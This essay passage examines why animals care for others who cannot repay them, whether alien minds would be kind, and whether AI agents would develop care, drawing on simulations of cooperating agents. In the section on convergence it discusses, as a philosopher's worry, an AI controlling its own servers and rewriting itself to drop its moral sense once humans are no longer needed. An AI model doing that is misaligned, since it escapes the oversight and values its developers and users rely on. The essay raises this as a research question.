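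*Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016) compiles 115 encounters between humpbacks and killer whales over 62 years. When humpbacks approached killer whales that were attacking prey, the humpbacks often harassed the attackers, and the prey sometimes escaped. Only 11% of the prey were humpbacks, and the rest belonged to ten other species, including seals, other whales and one species of fish.

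Most of these accounts came from bystanders, often on whale-watching boats, and they vary in accuracy. Observers are also more likely to report a humpback that charges at killer whales than one that swims past. *Foraging behaviour and ecology of transient killer whales* (2024) partly addresses this bias because it was a study of how killer whales hunt. It recorded 11 interactions between killer whales and humpbacks, mostly while the killer whales were chasing or eating other mammals. Some humpbacks placed themselves between the killer whales and a sea lion.

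Pitman and colleagues think humpbacks may respond to the calls of attacking killer whales without knowing what the prey is. A humpback that always responds will sometimes save a humpback calf, perhaps its own or a relative's. Let *b* be the average benefit when the prey is a humpback, counted in the helper's own offspring or their equivalent in relatives, and *c* the average loss each time the helper intervenes. If 11% of attacks are on humpbacks, always responding pays when

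$$0.11\,b > c$$

so the benefit must be about nine times the loss. This is plausible because killer whales target calves and rarely threaten adults. Pitman told BBC Wildlife's *Humpbacks protect other species from orca attacks* that he doubts humpbacks have moral codes, and that they probably just want to stop killer whales from getting their way.

But a humpback that answers a call by mistake could leave once it sees a seal. Some stay and keep interfering. They may benefit from driving killer whales away, whatever the prey, or an animal's distress may prompt them to protect it. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a 2025 review, still describes their motives as puzzling.

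### How bones can reveal care

Researchers can't observe early humans caring for each other, so they infer care from skeletons. Bone that has healed or changed shape around an injury shows that the person lived for some time afterwards. Researchers then ask what the person could no longer do and whether they could have survived without help.

Shanidar 1 was a Neanderthal man who lived in what is now Iraq about 50,000 years ago and died aged 40–50. A blow had crushed the bone around his left eye. He had lost his right forearm and hand, and he walked abnormally. Trinkaus and Villotte (2017) report in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* that bony growths had also blocked much of his ear canals, leaving him effectively deaf in the right ear and probably hard of hearing in the left. They argue that his hearing loss would have made him highly vulnerable to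 large predators if he had been alone.

An older case is a skull from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old. This person had lost almost all their teeth long enough before death for bone to fill the sockets. Some researchers concluded that other people must have helped this person eat.

The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler argued in 1991 that a person's survival with a severe impairment does not prove that their group was compassionate, because such people can still contribute to the group, and a group can keep someone alive while treating them badly. David DeGusta also argued in 2002 that other primates survive comparable damage, particularly tooth loss, without care from others.

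Evidence from living primates partly supports this objection. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a healthy wild baboon with no upper jaw or nose. *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* reports that 14 of 81 chimpanzees in the Sonso community had permanent hand injuries from snares. The worst affected, Tinka, was about 49 years old and had two severely deformed hands.

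Trinkaus and Villotte accept that some of the injuries cited as evidence of care may not have required it, including several of Shanidar 1's when considered individually. But they point out that some wild macaques with deformed limbs survived on food from people, so those macaques did have help. They also argue that critics of the Dmanisi case considered only the missing teeth and ignored the diseased jaw. This is fair, but a person with a sore mouth could still have pounded food or eaten marrow without help.

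The archaeologist Lorna Tilley proposed a more disciplined way to judge these cases. Researchers first describe the disease and the person's living conditions. They then work out which daily tasks the disease would have prevented and decide whether the person needed care to survive. If so, they reconstruct what the carers had to do and for how long. They consider what this suggests about the group only after these steps. Tilley also distinguishes direct support, such as feeding and nursing, from accommodation, such as letting someone do lighter work.

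By these tests, Shanidar 1 probably needed accommodation, because a half-deaf man with one hand would be much safer if his companions let him stay close. It is less clear that anyone had to nurse him after his injuries healed. He might have repaid his companions with knowledge or work, or they might have been returning help he gave when he was younger.

A disabled child is a better test because it has had little chance to help anyone. *The child who lived* (2024), by Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues, describes a Neanderthal child who lived to at least six with a malformed inner ear, which the researchers associate with Down syndrome. They argue that the mother probably needed help from others to provide the care the child needed.

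The child's survival would be remarkable if the diagnosis is right. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* reports ancient DNA evidence of Down syndrome in later humans, none of whom lived beyond 16 months. The child could offer little in return for care, but the helpers may all have been relatives, such as a grandmother or siblings. Shanidar 1's companions may have been unrelated to him, but they could have expected something in return. So neither case rules out both kinship and reciprocity as explanations for the care.

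The record is also biased towards care. If a group left a disabled baby to die, archaeologists will probably find no evidence of it. According to *Caring for people with disability and human growth*, Tilley lists 38 cases of probable care, the earliest from 1.77 million years ago, and says thousands of reports describe people who survived severe disease or injury. These numbers suggest that care was widespread, but we can't tell whether it was usual without knowing how many people received none.

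### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why animals or people might help those who cannot repay. They make different predictions about who should get help.

| Explanation | Who should get help |
|---|---|
| Kinship | Relatives, especially those that may still reproduce |
| Expected recovery | Individuals likely to become useful again |
| Reputation | Anyone, if potential mates or allies are watching |
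| Group benefit | Valuable members, especially in dangerous places |
| Parental feeling outside its original setting | Infants and others that seem helpless, even of another species |

Kinship explains why siblings are the first to adopt, but it does not explain adoption by unrelated adults. It also explains the care given by Christina, the Mahale mother, less well than it seems to. If her infant was never going to reproduce, the benefit *b* in Hamilton's rule was zero, and no degree of relatedness could make *rb* greater than *c*. Selection favours mothers who care for their infants because most infants can grow up to reproduce, but Christina kept caring for one that probably could not.

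If animals care for the injured because those they help may recover and return the help, we should see something like triage. Matabele ants fit this prediction well, since they leave their worst casualties behind. Licking a groupmate's wound also fits this explanation. An adopted orphan might likewise grow up to be an ally, but 11 of the 20 orphans that unrelated chimpanzees adopted were female. Females usually leave their birth community when they mature, which makes them less likely to return the help.

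The best support for reputation as an explanation comes from gorillas. *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas* cites a finding that the third of males friendliest to infants fathered 5.5 times as many young as the least friendly third, after researchers accounted for rank. Females may prefer friendly males, but something else about these males could have made them both friendlier and more successful. Boesch and colleagues have not established whether adopting helped male chimpanzees father more young, and attracting females would not explain why females adopt.

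Boesch and colleagues suggest that such care began because it benefited the group. Leopards are common at Taï, and the researchers suggest that the danger led chimpanzees to defend each other and tend the injured. They think this concern then extended to orphans. Unrelated adults accounted for 13 of 18 adoptions at Taï, compared with 2 of 10 at Gombe in Tanzania and 1 of 4 in the Sonso community, where there are no leopards. However, Hobaiter and colleagues note that Taï chimpanzees also spend more time together, which would let orphans bond with more adults.

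### Parental feeling in the wrong place

The last explanation builds on Stephanie Preston's hypothesis that helping grew out of parental care. If so, animals would sometimes feel parental toward young that aren't their own, as when people take in a stray kitten.

Only this explanation leads us to expect the strangest cases. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* suggests that a strong attraction to infants may be one cause of adoption. One of the adopters, Chio, had earlier carried a dead monkey of another species for more than a month. Carrying it could not help the monkey or win Chio an ally or a good reputation. The same attraction may also explain why bonobo females sometimes kidnap infants.

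We can attribute almost any unexplained kindness to spillover from parental care after the fact, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts details, such as more help for infants than for equally needy adults. Orphaned chimpanzees do get far more sustained help than injured adults, but nobody has compared the two under similar conditions. Adoption by males is harder to explain this way, because males do not normally raise young. Perhaps they inherit much of the same capacity for care as females but seldom meet an infant with nobody else to care for it.

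Tilley objects to treating health care as an extension of nurturing infants. *Care of Infants in the Past* quotes her argument that caring for a disabled person involves different motives and harder thinking. She is right that a carer must work out what a particular disease requires. But the wish to help could come from parental feeling even if the skill does not, and Christina changed how she walked, climbed and nursed to suit her infant. Tilley also doubts that biology explains human caregiving better than social learning does, and learning could certainly affect whom people think they should care for.

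If spillover is common, why hasn't natural selection removed it? Mistakes that do the helper little harm, such as a humpback's defence of a seal, are hardly worth avoiding. Adopting an orphan can harm a chimpanzee much more, but few chimpanzees ever meet an orphan without siblings, so selection against adoption may be weak. A mother who readily rejected odd-looking infants might sometimes reject a healthy one of her own.

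Spillover gives the broad claim only limited support. It shows that care can reach individuals who will never repay it, and the chimpanzee adoptions suggest that repeated contact affects who receives it. But contact seems to direct an existing feeling, and these cases don't show that contact created it. That fits the narrow claim better, because kindness would then follow from parental care.

How far care extends beyond a parent's own young may still depend on chance features of a species' ancestry. Ants also tend their young, but their help seems to follow narrow chemical signals, which leave less room for helping others by mistake. The broad claim would have much stronger support if there were a social species whose parents abandon their eggs but whose adults look after injured or orphaned strangers.

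## Would minds that evolved elsewhere be kind?

In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, whose workers kill their brothers, the drones. He wrote that unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

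Darwin still thought these people would have a conscience. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would acquire one once it became about as intelligent as humans. Hunger is strong but soon passes and is hard to recall afterwards, while the social instincts are always present. An animal that took a companion's food would later remember doing so but no longer feel the hunger that had made it seem worthwhile, and would be dissatisfied with itself. Once the animals had language, they would learn from public opinion what the group expected. But what they felt guilty about would depend on their instincts, so a bee with a conscience might feel guilty for not killing her brother.

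The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way to limit the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had used female infanticide, so intelligence evidently does not guarantee a milder method. His reply is fair, but most societies now condemn infanticide, which suggests that reflection can sometimes lead people to reject cruel methods, as Sidgwick hoped. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that Darwin's example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community, but what is good for a community can be terrible for outsiders and for some of its own members.

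A century later, the philosopher Michael Ruse asked a similar question about aliens in the title of a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* People who think moral truths hold everywhere should answer yes, whatever the Andromedans feel. Ruse and Wilson, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, object to treating ethical premises as independent of human evolution, like mathematical propositions. If they are right, it is hard to see why creatures that evolved differently should share our ethics. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* argues instead that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

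Even if the Golden Rule is true everywhere, aliens might not follow it. People can believe they ought to give more to charity and still not do it. To predict how aliens would behave, we need to know what they would care about, which depends on how they evolved.

### What natural selection makes likely

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks we can infer a lot about aliens because they must have evolved by natural selection. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), he argues that complex life cannot appear all at once, so some process must keep useful changes and discard harmful ones. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), he says that scientists have proposed no alternative to natural selection, but admits that believing something because he can't think of anything else is uncomfortable. His better argument is that selection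 happens wherever creatures vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they reproduce, so it would operate on most planets with life even if another process existed.

In *Darwin's Aliens* (2019), Samuel Levin and colleagues also start from natural selection, using evolutionary theory to predict what complex aliens would be like. Their argument does not cover everything that might count as life. The paper's illustrations include a simple replicating molecule that might not undergo natural selection, according to the University of Oxford's *What evolutionary biology tells us about how aliens could look*.

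Kershenbaum expects social life on other planets to face problems familiar from Earth. Flight evolved four times on Earth, always with wings, because there are few other ways to move through a fluid. He thinks mathematical rules of evolution limit social behaviour in a similar way, so two creatures that both gain by cooperating will tend to do so on any planet. His book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, as quoted in a review from the bookseller NHBS, counts cooperation among the "solutions to universal problems".

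Kershenbaum is less sure about help between relatives, because we don't know what aliens have instead of genes. Under Hamilton's rule, different species could evolve to help their relatives to very different degrees, depending on how they reproduce. Suppose aliens have three parents each, and every parent carries three copies of each gene and passes on one at random. Full siblings would then have a one-in-three chance of getting the same copy from any one parent, so their relatedness would be ⅓. Selection would favour helping a sibling only if the sibling gained more than three offspring for each one the helper gave up, compared with two for humans. If the aliens reproduced by splitting in half, relatedness between the halves would be 1, and selection would favour any help that gained one half more offspring than the other gave up.

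Aliens with advanced technology might be more predictable. An astrobiologist argues in Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* that such aliens must pass knowledge from one generation to the next, which requires a social structure and limits how aggressive they can be. His example is *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human relative that lived more than four million years ago. He says its females chose their own mates, which made the species less aggressive and more tolerant of outsiders. That is a lot to infer from fossils. He also expects intelligent aliens to have predatory ancestors because hunting favours intelligence, but elephants are intelligent and eat plants.

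### Cooperating with each other and caring about us

None of these arguments shows that aliens would be kind to humans. The cells of an alien's body would probably cooperate, but cells can also cooperate to harm outsiders, as immune cells do when they kill intruders. On Earth, much of life's complexity arose through major transitions, in which individuals that had lived independently joined to form a new kind of individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* distinguishes transitions between relatives, such as the cells that formed the first animals, from those between unrelated partners, such as the two organisms that combined to form the complex cell. Levin and colleagues think that complex aliens probably evolved through such transitions too, under similarly restrictive conditions.

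Societies can also be cooperative within and hostile to outsiders, as those of Argentine ants and chimpanzees are. Aliens would have to cooperate to build a spacecraft, but they could do so just as well without caring about anyone outside their own civilisation.

Kershenbaum doubts that aliens would come to dominate us. He thinks that fear of invasion is left over from 1950s science fiction, and that advanced civilisations would have outgrown the fear of being dominated by others. His strongest evidence is that we see no sign of a galactic empire. But this is weak evidence that aliens are kind, because we would also see no empire if there were no aliens nearby, or if technological civilisations soon died out, which he thinks is likely.

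### The case for contingency

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence, argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that human kindness grew out of shortcuts. Early humans needed to predict who was a friend and who might betray them. The easiest way to model another person's brain was to use their own, which worked in much the same way. But evolution did not fully separate imagining another's pain from feeling one's own, so we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love also blurred into a general goodwill, because they evolved before humans could manage relationships by explicit reasoning.

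Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alien species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups. Its members might recognise that one individual shares 50% of their inheritance and another 12.5%, and treat each accordingly. They might form alliances only on the basis of kinship or explicit agreement, without developing a feeling of fellowship that could extend to anyone. Humans would be safe from such a species only if they had something to offer in a bargain.

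Aliens with families like those of ants might not need general goodwill either, because close relatedness could hold their colonies together. The astrobiologist in Air & Space Magazine thinks such species adapt poorly because much of their behaviour is genetically programmed. That may have more to do with insects' small brains than with how they are related.

Accidents of culture also shaped human kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian belief in the equality of souls before God played a large part in ending most slavery, and that people might not have come to care about everyone without some such belief. Darwin was more optimistic. He thought that once people sympathised with strangers in their own nation, only an "artificial barrier" would stop them from sympathising with people of all nations, and eventually with all sentient beings.

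*The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) tries to explain this wider concern by how ideas spread from person to person. It cites a survey of more than 300 people at two animal rights demonstrations in 1988, in which 72% said that their reading was very important in drawing them into the movement. If concern for other species spreads partly through books and pamphlets, an alien species could have the feelings that kindness requires but lack the tradition that extends them to us. But the history of slavery shows only one route to wider concern, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are surely others.

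In a footnote, they write that they would be "only saddened, not shocked" if just 1% of the aliens we met cared about outsiders like us, but they don't offer that figure as their best estimate. Participants in an online discussion have also attributed to Yudkowsky a guess that about 5% of aliens would be kind. This is second-hand, and one participant called it a "wild guess", so we should not treat it as a considered forecast.

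### Is human kindness a fluke?

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Soares, arguing that kindness may not be so unusual. By kindness he meant caring at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on this. Humans meet this low standard while killing billions of farm animals, so aliens could be kind in Christiano's sense and still be very dangerous to us.

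Christiano's first argument is that humans, the only species we know of that can build advanced technology, are kind to at least this small degree. Suppose we are unsure whether 90% of such species are kind or only 1%. If humans are a random sample, their kindness multiplies the odds of the first possibility against the second by 90. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 99% sure that kindness is common, and someone who began by giving it a 1% chance should now give it about 48%. One case can change our estimate a great deal, but the result still depends heavily on where we started. Christiano thinks the arguments for starting low are mostly guesses about minds nobody understands.

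One objection is that humans may be asking about kindness only because they happen to be kind. Any species could pick out its own peculiarities and conclude that minds everywhere must share them. Christiano accepts this objection for something like art, which we would not ask about if humans did not make it. But he thinks that any species about to build a powerful artificial mind would wonder whether that mind would spare it. Cruel creatures have as much reason to ask this as gentle ones, so human kindness does not explain why humans ask it.

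Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that helped make humans kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to understand others, and religion. Christiano countered that if each of these adds some kindness, other species will have their own mixtures of such causes, and humans are less likely to be an extreme case.

This argument depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and a species has an even chance of having each one, independently of the others.

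| How the causes work | Share of species that are kind |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten is enough | 99.9% |
| Two are essential, and at least one of the other eight is needed | 25% |
| All ten are needed | 0.1% |

A list of ten causes can therefore make kindness look almost certain or almost impossible. Christiano assumes that the causes mostly add up, and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if many are essential. The animal record suggests something in between. If ants help without caring, kinship, shared care of the young and interdependence are not enough by themselves. But consolation in chimpanzees suggests that shared care of the young is not essential. The percentages in the table are only illustrations, but they show why it would be more useful to learn which causes are essential than to find more.

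Christiano took one argument for the rarity of kindness more seriously. Humans evolved their feelings before they became very intelligent. If selection had continued to act on those feelings afterward, humans might have learned to be kind only when it benefited them, and eventually become less kind. An alien species that had been intelligent for a million years might have gone through this. But selection would remove kindness only if kindness left individuals with fewer offspring, and caring a tiny amount about the weak might have too little effect to matter.

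### Many ways to care

Soares replied that caring about what others want can take many forms, and most of them might not be good for us. A powerful alien might grant each of our wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might satisfy a baby's wishes without letting the baby grow up. It might respect the preferences we state, the ones we reveal by our choices, or the ones we would have after long reflection, and these could lead to very different futures.

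Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same money on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thought that if humans met a young alien species, they would probably teach it about friendship too, instead of just giving it what it wanted. Their concern would be sincere, but shaped by their own ideas about how others should live.

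Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help another species would ask what it wanted, respect its independence, and try something else if it hated their plan. He did not think it takes a rare and exact kind of caring to help others without doing something they consider as bad as murder. Another participant pointed out that anyone worried about doing harm could leave the aliens alone.

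Christiano has the stronger argument if aliens can talk to us and are willing to listen. A helper doesn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people are begging it to stop. But Soares has found a weakness in the comparison with humans. The Texan's mistake applies if we assume that aliens would care about us in the way humans do, though it may not apply to the broader question of whether they would care. Christina, the chimpanzee mother who changed how she walked and climbed to suit her disabled infant, had a body and needs much like her infant's. An alien would have to learn what is good for us without that advantage.

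### What other animals add to a sample of one

Animals on Earth enlarge the sample, but by less than the number of species suggests, because they share one origin of life and many share brain chemistry and ways of raising young. Kershenbaum answers a similar worry about intelligence by pointing out that octopuses and humans evolved it separately from a very simple common ancestor. We have no example that distant for care. Birds and mammals are the best candidates for having evolved it separately, but, as Powell warns in his account of convergence, machinery they both inherited may have made care easier to evolve in each.

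Other animals show which traits can exist without each other. Norway rats return favours without forming obvious friendships, and octopuses are clever although their young never know a parent. A species could therefore be intelligent, cooperative and fair in its dealings without being kind. Kershenbaum suggests that social life drives intelligence because animals need to remember favours and plan alliances. If so, intelligent aliens would usually have some interest in one another, but that interest might be entirely strategic.

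The record also casts doubt on parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Fear contagion in zebrafish suggests that some of the mechanisms behind empathy are much older than primate politics. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and the age of these mechanisms doesn't make them any less accidental. But their early origin means that aliens would not need a history much like ours to develop that part of empathy.

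Tracking kinship exactly may also be hard. To know that another individual shares 50% of its inheritance, even an alien good at arithmetic would need to know who that individual's parents were, or detect the individual's genes by smell or some other sense. Creatures that rely on familiarity instead, as chimpanzees seem to, will sometimes treat unrelated companions as kin, and kindness can begin with such mistakes.

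Kindness to another species would require a larger mistake, or a deliberate extension of concern, and in other animals we have only scattered cases, such as the dolphin that adopted a whale calf. Even within species, Darwin noticed that animals rarely help those who cannot repay them. He described a blind pelican in Utah so fat that its companions must have fed it for a long time, and crows in India that fed blind companions. He thought such cases were too rare for a special instinct to have evolved, and took them as signs of sympathy. If he was right, the best sign that an alien species might be kind to us would be that its members had long cared for dependent young and recognised one another's needs, and that they sometimes helped those who could never be useful to them.

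### A social species imagining aliens

Humans had to cooperate before anyone could build a telescope. Any observers who ask about alien minds probably had to cooperate first too, so we can infer little from our own sociability about how common sociability is among minds in general. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about intelligence in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so finding it on Earth does not show that it is common. From the timing of major evolutionary steps on Earth, they conclude that such steps would typically take longer than Earth's lifetime.

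Whether this bias affects Christiano's first argument depends on which minds we want to know about. If kindness helps a species build a civilisation, human kindness is misleading evidence about evolved minds in general but reasonable evidence about those that build civilisations. If kindness makes no difference, human kindness is evidence about both.

Our imagination is biased too, as Kracher (2006) observes in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, because imaginary aliens reflect the philosophy of whoever invents them. The astronomer Carl Sagan admired reason, and the aliens in his novel *Contact* are powerful, rational and benign. The novelist David Brin's aliens are diverse, confused and often quarrelsome. Kracher thinks that invented aliens are useful for thinking about morality only if they could have evolved in our universe. By that standard, anyone who imagines perfectly kind aliens should be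 able to explain why the aliens' kinder ancestors left more descendants, or how kindness survived as a by-product of something else.

Contact with aliens would not give us a fair sample either. Kershenbaum points out that other planets may be full of creatures like dolphins, with rich social lives but no hands to build a transmitter, and we would never hear from them. "In some ways we're condemned to find life that's like us," he told Nautilus. Aliens that travelled to Earth would be even less representative, because they would not include species content to stay at home.

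## What does the animal evidence imply for minds that did not evolve?

Social animals have parents and evolved brains as well as companions, so no field study can isolate the effect of repeated interaction. Artificial agents can interact thousands of times without being related, raising young or inheriting emotions. If the broad claim is right and repeated interaction tends to produce kindness, care should sometimes appear in artificial agents too. If the narrow claim is right, they might learn to cooperate but would have no particular reason to care.

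Researchers can also check motives more easily in software than in animals. They know what they rewarded an agent for during training, and they can make its partner unable to help in return and see whether the agent still helps. But simple agents are a harsh test of the broad claim, because a program that moves a dot around a grid may be no more capable of concern than a bacterium.

### The case for convergence

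In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) compares morality to the streamlined bodies that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. She suggests that any intelligent social beings would probably adopt certain norms because those norms keep cooperation stable. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without such a rule tend to die out. An AI might inherit such norms from earlier models or adopt them because doing so is rational, provided it lives among other agents and cooperation stays mutually beneficial.

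A norm of sparing members of one's own group might do little for humans. Argentine ants, for instance, spare their nestmates but fight other supercolonies. For such a norm to protect us, an AI would have to count us as members of its group. Another serious limit is that, in repeated games, a player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who can return nothing.

Sekatskaya herself raises the further problem that an AI in control of its own servers could rewrite itself, and might delete its moral sense once it no longer needed humans. She compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. She thinks people with a moral sense would refuse the pill even for a reward, because they would judge the offer with the feelings the pill would remove. An AI might likewise keep its moral sense if it identified with its values and people gave it rights instead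 of forcing those values on it.

This is a good answer for an AI that already cares, but it doesn't explain how the AI came to care. An AI that had merely found cooperation useful would have no reason to refuse the pill once cooperation stopped being useful. Her example also fits the narrow claim, since we would expect strong feelings about babies in a species that raises helpless young.

Softmax, a start-up in San Francisco, bases its research on a similar idea. Core Memory's *Exclusive Emmett Shear is back with Softmax* reports that Shear, a co-founder, thinks the same general principles align ants in a colony, people in a team and cells in a body. Softmax's *Scaling alignment* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals that depend on each other come to share the goal of helping their group flourish. The company hopes to produce this first in small groups of agents that learn together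 in simple game-like worlds, and eventually between AI systems and humans.

Softmax's main example is the body, whose cells do different jobs but serve the same organism. But a body's cells all descend from one cell, and ants mostly live in families, whereas people and AI systems are not related. Softmax also stresses mutual dependence, which is one of the pressures in the narrow claim. If its simulations succeed, they may support the narrow claim more than the broad one.

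### Soares's case against convergence

Nate Soares made the opposing case in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He accepts that kindness probably helped human ancestors form alliances, but he thinks other traits could have served the same purpose. An agent could earn a reputation for honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge completely with its allies.

The best reply is Robert Frank's argument that sincere feeling, unlike concern for reputation, makes someone trustworthy even when nobody is watching. Software might not need feelings to be trustworthy, because partners could inspect its code. However, a commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* points out that an agent can lie about which code it is running, and that constantly checking everyone would take a lot of energy. If checking is hard enough, a trustworthy character may again be easier, though the agent would only need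 to be trustworthy towards useful partners.

Soares also argues that human kindness depends on many details, such as how long our patience lasts and which kinds of cheating we notice. A mind that evolved or learned different details might not be recognisably kind. Another commenter replied that designers needn't repeat human evolution, because they can study the mechanisms it produced and build something similar. This is a fair point about engineering, but it doesn't show that different minds would develop kindness independently, and the commenter agrees that niceness "will not just happen by default".

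Animal research is most relevant to the part of Soares's case about empathy. If human empathy comes from using one's own brain to model other people, as he and Yudkowsky suggest, an AI that models people with separate machinery might not have it.

*Against empathy-by-default* quotes Beren Millidge's argument that empathy arises by default in brains like ours. A brain can't experience every situation beforehand, so it learns to guess from similar situations how good or bad a new one will be. "I am hurt" and "my friend is hurt" are similar, so a brain that has learned to dislike the first may also dislike the second. If AI systems learn the same way, they might develop empathy too.

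Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, thinks this spillover would soon disappear. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look similar, but will learn otherwise after one bite. A learner would likewise discover that a friend's meal does not fill its own stomach. Byrnes concludes that lasting sympathy requires a specific evolved mechanism.

The animal evidence fits Byrnes's view better. Meadow voles and most macaques learn from experience, yet researchers have not seen them console others. Millidge allows that evolution can reduce natural empathy, which could explain these cases, but then his theory could fit almost any result. A commenter suggests that the spillover might last where a companion's wellbeing predicts one's own, as in very social species whose young cannot survive alone. This is plausible, but like the narrow claim, it makes empathy depend on interdependence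 and care of young.

Finally, Soares expects that an AI examining its own goals might replace kindness with another way of forming alliances. One reply, similar to Sekatskaya's, is that an agent that already valued altruism would try to protect that value. Soares could be right about agents whose kindness is shallow but wrong about those that have come to endorse it.

### Agents that learn from scratch

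Some people who replied to Soares wanted experiments to settle the question. The most relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Researchers place several agents in a sequential social dilemma, a simple video game in which selfish play can benefit an individual but harm the group. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes three of these games. In Clean Up, apples keep growing only if some agents clean a river, which earns them no direct reward. In Commons Harvest, agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. In Escape Room, some agents must pull a lever, to their own disadvantage, so that others can leave.

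Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced such games in 2017. In a game about gathering apples, agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and became aggressive when apples were scarce. These results were more mixed than the summary in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), in which agents that learn independently end up defecting even when all would do better by cooperating.

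It is easy to see why a selfish learner would stop cleaning the river. Suppose there are five agents, and one that cleans gives up an apple but makes three more grow, which all five share equally. The cleaner gets back only 0.6 of an apple. Now suppose the researchers also reward it for each apple the others eat, at *k* times the rate for its own. The others gain 2.4 apples, so cleaning pays when

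$$0.6 + 2.4k > 1$$

which means that *k* must be more than one sixth. A little concern for others is enough to keep the river clean, but the researchers had to supply it.

Many successful methods work this way. Researchers have added other agents' rewards to an agent's own, or penalised the agent for earning more or less than its companions. Others have taught agents to answer defection with defection, as in tit for tat. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still treats sustaining cooperation without being exploited as an open problem for agents that learn only from their own reward.

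In a 2019 study mentioned in the same paper, Jane Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to shape agents' internal rewards, which encouraged altruism. This is closer to a natural origin for care. But they made selection act on groups as well as individuals, so their result does not show that repeated meetings are enough to produce altruism.

Some software agents learn to cooperate without a built-in concern for others. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that cooperation persists at a moderate level in the prisoner's dilemma when players learn from history, even if they are short-sighted. It also cites work in which cooperation emerged only when players interacted with and learned from overlapping sets of neighbours. Repeated contact can therefore produce cooperation in software under some conditions, but these results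 are not evidence of care, because the players learned from the rewards of cooperating.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* comes closest to testing Soares's idea about empathy. Its agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use the same model to judge how well another agent is doing. This can be accurate when the two agents like the same things, but it can mislead when they don't, as when a host who loves spicy food assumes that every guest does. The agent acts on its judgement because its designers gave it a preference about how others fare. This fits Byrnes's view that a mind can model others without caring about them.

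### Farms that share with humans

The agents in these games can usually benefit from one another's help. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) adds humans who give nothing back. It simulates 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each farm has an AI agent that uses a language model to make decisions according to a short written constitution. A barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each then chooses how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

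Each round, 40 farms died. Farms that had invested more were more likely to replace them with new farms, which inherited their constitutions. The agents also revised their constitutions after each round. Sending beer to humans slowed a farm's expansion and brought it no direct return, so it was the closest thing to kindness in the simulation.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds. Altruists had to send humans at least half their beer. Enforcers followed the same rule and also refused to trade with any farm that did not commit to sending at least 40%. Norm enforcers followed the enforcers' rules and also refused partners that were not similarly selective about their own partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers sent less and relaxed their trading rules when others were sharing little.

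| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Simple altruism disappeared quickly. The farms that began with it still almost always traded with the partners they needed, but they gave less and less to the humans, who had nothing to trade. Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions sent humans only about 6% of their beer.

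Norm enforcement works only while most farms practise it. Suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to humans, and a proportion *u* of all farms is selfish. The enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, so each group can trade only within itself. On average, an enforcer can invest ½(1 − *u*) and a selfish farm can invest *u*. The enforcers grow faster when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-u) > u$$

which means that *u* must be less than one third. Enforcers can therefore drive out a few selfish farms, but they lose ground once more than a third of farms are selfish. Pragmatic norm enforcers cope better because they give up less when they are outnumbered. They sent humans the most beer overall, though their sharing also declined.

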